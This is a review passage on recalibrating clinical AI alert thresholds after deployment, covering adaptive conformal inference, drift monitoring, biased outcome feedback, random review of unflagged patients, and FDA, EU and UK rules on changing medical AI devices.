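Larger models may have smaller performance gaps between patient groups. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 extracted symptoms from notes with a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A three-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. One of the two test sets included only one Asian and two Black patients, too few to support any conclusion about race.

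Some projects cannot check whether their system misses more cases in one patient group than in another. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes a system that finds signs of frailty in discharge summaries. Its developers could not compare groups because the organisations that held the data did not let them link notes to patient identifiers, a rule that protected patients' privacy.

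## Updating thresholds after deployment

A refitted threshold suits the patients whose data the hospital used to fit it, but later patients, notes or equipment may differ again. The hospital can refit the threshold periodically, or adjust it slightly each time it learns a patient's outcome.

### A threshold that moves with each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. An ordinary conformal threshold limits an error rate only if new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Adaptive conformal inference drops that condition and adjusts the error target after each outcome:

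α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − error(t))

Here α is the error rate the hospital tolerates, and α(t) is the working target that determines the threshold for patient t. error(t) is 1 if the system made an error on that patient and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, an error lowers the working target by 0.009 and a correct result raises it by 0.001. The target therefore stays level when there is one error for every nine correct results.

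In the worked example, the goal is to limit missed cases, so the rule uses only patients who have the condition. With a working target of 0.1, the threshold is 0.718, the score that 10% of the validation cases fall below. One missed case lowers the target to 0.091 and the threshold to 0.665. One detected case would instead raise them to 0.101 and 0.724.

A large step size follows changes quickly but makes the threshold swing, and a very small one is little better than a fixed threshold. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. They show results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, which they chose because a fixed target clearly failed on them. In the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version's coverage fell sharply for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed within the range that chance would produce.

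### What the long-run average guarantees

The rule has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. After T outcomes, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting target. With the values above, this is 91/T. After 1,000 outcomes the average could still be anywhere from 0.9% to 19.1%, and after 10,000 it must lie between 9.1% and 10.9%. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the condition, 10,000 outcomes take 100,000 patients.

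The proof depends on the working target never going far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the system flags everyone, so it cannot miss a case and the target rises. Above 1, it flags nobody, and the next missed case lowers the target. The target's net change equals γ × (α × T − the number of errors). Because this change is limited, the number of errors must stay close to α × T.

This average does not give an error rate for the next patient, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the ordinary conformal one. A system can average 10% error and still miss every case in one bad fortnight, or most of the cases in a small patient group.

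In the worked example, catching 90% of the harder cases requires a threshold of −0.282, which corresponds to a working target of 0.011. Starting from 0.1, the target would reach 0.02 after about 55 patients with the condition, and the system would miss about 14 of them instead of the intended five or six. Near 0.011, a single miss lowers the target to 0.002, and a second one soon afterwards takes it below zero. The system then alerts on every patient until it has detected seven or eight more cases. The long-run average miss rate would be right, but partly because the system sometimes alerted on everyone.

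### Coverage regained with uninformative answers

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* shows the same effect on real data, though from supply chains rather than patients. The study trained models on records from before February 2020, chose the conformal thresholds on records from February to July 2020, and tested the models on later ones. Each model was meant to give a list of possible answers that included the right one 90% of the time. Coverage, the share of lists that included the right answer, fell by less than 20 percentage points on five of the eight tasks and collapsed on the other three.

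| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Gain from adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 47.5 points |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.8 points |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 60.0 points |

The updating rule recovered most of the lost coverage but made the lists much longer. For the sales group, a typical list contained 74% to 89% of all 459 answers. Only the shipping-condition model remained usable, with lists of about 30% of the 45 answers. Adding the gains to the coverage without updating gives 69% to 84%, short of the 90% target. The unmodified rule would have had to come within a fraction of a point of 90% over the roughly 89,000 test records, so the implementation probably limited how far the working target could fall, or the comparison used different runs.

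The lists grew because changing the threshold cannot restore a model's ranking of the answers. A clinical alert with the same problem would flag almost every patient. Retraining the models every quarter helped somewhat in two of the three tasks, by 19 and 16 points, and hardly at all in the third.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Before outcomes are known, a hospital can check for distribution shift by comparing new patients with the validation cohort on their inputs (ages, laboratory values, the length of notes), their scores, and the share flagged. In the worked example, the scores and the share flagged would look like this.

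| Population | Average score | Patients flagged | Missed cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation cohort | 0.20 | 30% | 10 |
| Only 2% have the condition | 0.04 | 25% | 2 |
| Harder cases | 0.10 | 27% | 39 |
| Every score 0.5 higher | 0.70 | 47% | 4 |

The change that almost quadruples missed cases has the least effect on both monitored figures. The share flagged among 1,000 patients varies by nearly three points in either direction through chance alone, so a fall from 30% to 27% would probably go unnoticed. If the harder cases also rose from 10% to 18% of patients, the system would still flag 30% but miss about 70 cases per 1,000 patients. Flag rates reveal a change much better when it moves every score, as the mammography software upgrade in Scotland did.

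*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes a hospital that switched off a sepsis model because its alerts more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper's own models, which predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, had no such surge in alerts. The researchers trained them on earlier years and tested them on records up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the shift had not affected the models' usefulness. That conclusion is less secure for sepsis, because only about 2% of patients had it and a yearly comparison of so few cases could easily miss a real decline.

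#### Detectors that fire for harmless changes

Statistical tests for changed inputs are very sensitive and often raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that classifies small images of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new images came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. They measured how far each new hospital's images lay from the reference images, as a multiple of the ordinary variation within the reference images.

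| | First new site | Second new site |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, two general measures | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

A simple classifier could also tell either site's images from the reference images, so every input detector gave an alarm at both sites. By one measure, the site with the harmless shift was twice as far from the reference as the site with the harmful one. Only the model's confidence, measured as the average distance of its tumour probability from 50%, moved in the same direction as its AUROC. At the first new site, many probabilities had shifted towards 50%, for both tumours and normal tissue.

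Guan and Zhou recommend input tests as an early warning and confidence as the sign of actual harm. Their evidence about confidence is weak. They divided each site into 20 batches, and the pattern held in all 40, but the batches came from only two hospitals, so they amount to two independent cases. Tumours also made up half of every batch. In a clinic, a change in how common tumours are would shift average confidence even if the model worked as well as before.

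The supply-chain study contradicts them on confidence. Three standard detectors reported a shift in all eight tasks, including one where coverage fell by 0.1 points and one where it fell by 77. The size of the reported shift had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. In the three tasks where coverage collapsed, the models became more confident. They relied heavily on one input whose new values they had not been trained on, and they gave arbitrary answers with high probability. A hospital that treated rising confidence as a sign of reliability would have misjudged the worst failures.

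How heavily a model relied on its single most important input predicted these failures better than any comparison of the data. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, that input's share of the model's total feature importance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. A developer can compute this share before deployment, but it predicted little for random forests and neural networks, so it is unlikely to help with a language model.

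#### Monitoring by patient cohort

Overall averages can also hide a change that affects only some patients. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that a model should return a group of similar earlier patients and their outcomes instead of a risk score. For a patient with a rising creatinine level, a sign of failing kidneys, it would return patients with similar illnesses and laboratory trends, and the share who developed kidney injury. Zheng intends the cohort to serve as both an explanation for the clinician and a signal of drift.

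Comparing new patients with similar earlier patients would help a hospital see which kind of patient has changed, either because the new patients no longer have close counterparts or because they fare differently from them. But comparing how patients fare requires outcome data, and results from small cohorts are noisy. If 10 of 100 earlier patients developed kidney injury and 20 of the next 100 similar patients did, that would be only borderline evidence of a change. Zheng presents the idea as a framework with five hypotheses that researchers have yet to test.

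### Why clinical feedback misleads

A hospital eventually needs outcome data, because monitoring without it cannot show whether a threshold still works. A rule for updating the threshold needs the outcome of each decision soon afterward and for every patient, which clinical records seldom provide.

#### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital learns whether a patient died within 90 days only after 90 days. In the meantime, the system keeps making decisions with the old threshold. According to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), this delay can make an updating rule overshoot.

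Suppose the cases in the worked example become harder, and the outcomes of the next 50 patients with the condition arrive together. The system will have missed about 19 of them. Applying the updates one after another lowers the working target from 0.1 to about −0.04, whereas it could never have gone below −0.01 if the outcomes had arrived promptly. The system then flags everyone until it receives the outcomes of 40 more detected cases, which also arrive late. The paper's remedy is to average outcomes that come from the same round of predictions and arrive together, then make a single update. Here that would lower the target by only about 0.003, which prevents the overshoot but leaves the threshold wrong for longer.

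El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which each update starts from the target in force when the system made the prediction. With a delay of five patients, the target for patient 6 depends only on the target and outcome for patient 1, and the target for patient 7 only on those for patient 2, so the rule splits into five separate sequences, each updated a fifth as often. Applying the guarantee to each sequence and adding up gives a limit of 91 × delay / T. With a delay of 50, the average error over 10,000 outcomes could be 45 percentage points from its target in the worst case.

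El Halabi and Brandt argue that a delay matters only relative to how long past errors remain informative. In simulations where the link between errors faded steadily, the ratio of the delay to the fading time explained performance well, but it was less useful for two more complicated patterns. A hospital can still use the idea as a rough check. If a wave of influenza changes the patient mix for eight weeks and outcomes take 90 days to observe, every correction based on those patients will arrive after the wave has ended.

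#### Outcomes recorded mainly for flagged patients

Clinicians test the patients a system flags more often than other patients, so a case the system misses may never be recorded. Ulichney and Coston point out that a clinical tool can in this way affect the labels that researchers later use to evaluate it.

Because of this gap, an updating rule can make the threshold drift steadily. Suppose the patients in the worked example have not changed and the threshold of 0.718 is still right. Staff record the condition in every flagged patient who has it, but in only one in five of those the system missed. Per 1,000 patients, the record contains all 90 detected cases but only 2 of the 10 missed ones. The apparent miss rate is 2%, well under the 10% target, so the rule raises the threshold. After 250 patients with the condition, true sensitivity has fallen to about 77%.

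The drift stops only when the recorded miss rate reaches 10%. At that point the system detects 643 of every 1,000 patients with the condition and misses 357. Staff record 71 of the missed cases, which is 10% of the 714 recorded cases. Sensitivity is 64%, but the hospital calculates 90% from its records. If staff recorded none of the missed cases, the target would rise by 0.001 with every detected case, and after 900 detected cases the system would alert on nobody.

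Most updating methods assume that the true label becomes available for every case, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) developed a method for cases where the label becomes visible only if the system's list of answers includes it. Their example is a user who can confirm a document only if the search returned it. The method assumes that new cases come from a stable population, which rules out most of the changes that make updating necessary. The 2026 paper aims to remove that assumption.

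#### Random review of unflagged patients

A hospital can correct the drift by checking a random sample of unflagged patients and scaling up the number of missed cases found. If reviewers check 10% of these patients, each missed case counts as ten. At the drifted threshold, the system leaves about 890 of every 1,000 patients unflagged. A review of 89 of them would find three or four missed cases, which represent about 36 among all 890. The estimated miss rate is then close to the true 36%, so the rule lowers the threshold.

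Random selection of unflagged patients for review is essential because the hospital then knows each patient's chance of review. It therefore does not need to assume, as Ulichney and Coston's method for correcting missing labels does, that the recorded data explain which patients doctors tested.

The review gives noisy results and takes staff time. At the correct threshold of 0.718, a 10% review covers about 70 patients per 1,000 and finds one missed case on average, but about a third of the time it finds none. A single missed case, which counts as ten, lowers the working target by 0.09, almost to zero. The hospital should therefore pool several months of reviews before it changes the threshold, or use a much smaller step. At ten minutes per record, the review takes about 12 hours per 1,000 patients. It also works only if the record shows whether the patient had the condition. If a disease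 can be recognised only with a test, reviewers would have to test the sampled patients.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a related problem in which the system either gives a prediction or asks for the true label, so it learns the label only when it doesn't predict. Random review of unflagged patients is more convenient for a hospital because the system still makes its decision and a reviewer checks it afterwards.

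When a condition is rare, a hospital has to use the same few cases to correct for the shift, choose the threshold and test the result. The 43 children with serious aneurysms in Fuzhou, split three ways, would leave about 14 for each purpose. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) considers systems that release some patients without review, and treats releasing a patient who has the condition as the error that matters. It warns that summary figures can look acceptable when there are too few cases to support releasing any patients without review.

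#### Outcomes that treatment changes

An alert should lead to treatment, which can prevent the outcome the alert predicted. A correct alert is then recorded as a false alarm. Suppose a model issues 300 alerts for deterioration, 90 of them for patients who would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 90, the recorded PPV falls from 30% to 15%, although the alerts are as accurate as before and have helped 45 patients.

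The effect on the threshold depends on which error the rule limits. The record now contains 45 detected cases and 10 missed ones, an apparent miss rate of 18%, so a rule that limits missed cases lowers the threshold. Given the same record, a rule that limits false alarms raises the threshold and withdraws alerts from some of the patients who benefited. The table shows where a rule with a target of 10% missed cases would settle under each kind of feedback, for 1,000 patients.

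| Recorded outcomes | Threshold | Recorded sensitivity | True sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 90% | 90% | 213 |
| One in five missed cases recorded | 1.63 | 90% | 64% | 46 |
| Treatment prevents half of the flagged outcomes | 0.38 | 90% | 95% | 317 |
| Both problems | 1.22 | 90% | 78% | 100 |

The recorded sensitivity is 90% in every row, so a hospital that monitored only this figure could not tell these situations apart. Randomly reviewing unflagged patients would correct the estimate in the second row but not the third, where the distorted outcomes are those of flagged patients. Reviewers would have to judge from evidence recorded before treatment whether each flagged patient was already becoming ill when the alert appeared. The hospital could also withhold a random share of alerts, which would give the clearest answer but is hard to justify if the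 alerts work.

Automatically updating a clinical threshold after every outcome is hard to recommend unless outcomes are known quickly, recorded completely and unaffected by the alert. Flags on draft notes come closest to meeting these conditions, because a reviewer can check any note within minutes. In other settings, it is safer to refit the threshold on a schedule, using patients selected at random for review. This also gives someone the chance to ask why the threshold needs to change.

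### Who may change a threshold

#### United States

Manufacturers of AI devices can agree on changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, then make them without a new application for each. To do this, they include a plan in their application to market the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version described its recommendations as non-binding and left manufacturers free to propose another approach.

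*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review from November 2026, stresses that an agreed plan for changes gives no general permission for autonomous learning or new uses. *AEGIS*, from October 2026, describes marketed AI devices as generally locked and requiring controlled validation even for changes within such a plan. A threshold that moved after every patient would fit poorly with that requirement. A manufacturer could more easily plan for a new threshold at each site or after each equipment upgrade, fixing the permitted range and the test beforehand.

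*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The developers retrained the system under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The protocol required the new version to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data were not used in retraining, and to perform no worse than the old version in subgroups.

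Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% included all the elements the researchers looked for. Without a plan, a manufacturer that wants to change a device's threshold has to work out whether the change needs a new submission.

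FDA's position on language models is less settled. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on topics including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Many language-model tools may escape device review because FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can check themselves, as Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* explains. Whoever runs a tool outside FDA's oversight can change its threshold without asking the agency.

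#### European Union and United Kingdom

In the EU, an AI system that counts as a medical device falls under both device law and the AI Act. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 43(4) will require a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", except for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment. This exemption resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act leaves open how precisely the provider must define a change. Device law has no matching concept. It handles changes through the manufacturer's quality system and through notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices. A manufacturer cannot yet be sure that a plan to adjust thresholds within a stated range would satisfy both laws.

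The UK regulator, the MHRA, agreed guiding principles on change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. The principles call for changes that are clearly defined and verifiable, but they do not provide a legal route for changing a threshold. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. International practice may converge, as the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

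#### Inside the hospital

How hospitals update thresholds depends on who built the system. In Scotland, the vendor set new thresholds for the mammography system after the problem appeared in the screening data. Epic lets each hospital fine-tune its sepsis model, so hospitals partly decide the alert score. A hospital that builds its own model can change the threshold whenever it likes, so the quality of the decision depends on the hospital's own review. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts supported the plan, which would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

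A hospital that buys a locked device has fewer choices. It can monitor the flag rate, review a sample of unflagged patients, and ask the vendor for a new threshold. If the vendor will not provide one, the hospital can switch the device off. The hospital may notice the problem before the regulator does, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event and, as *AEGIS* points out, FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it.
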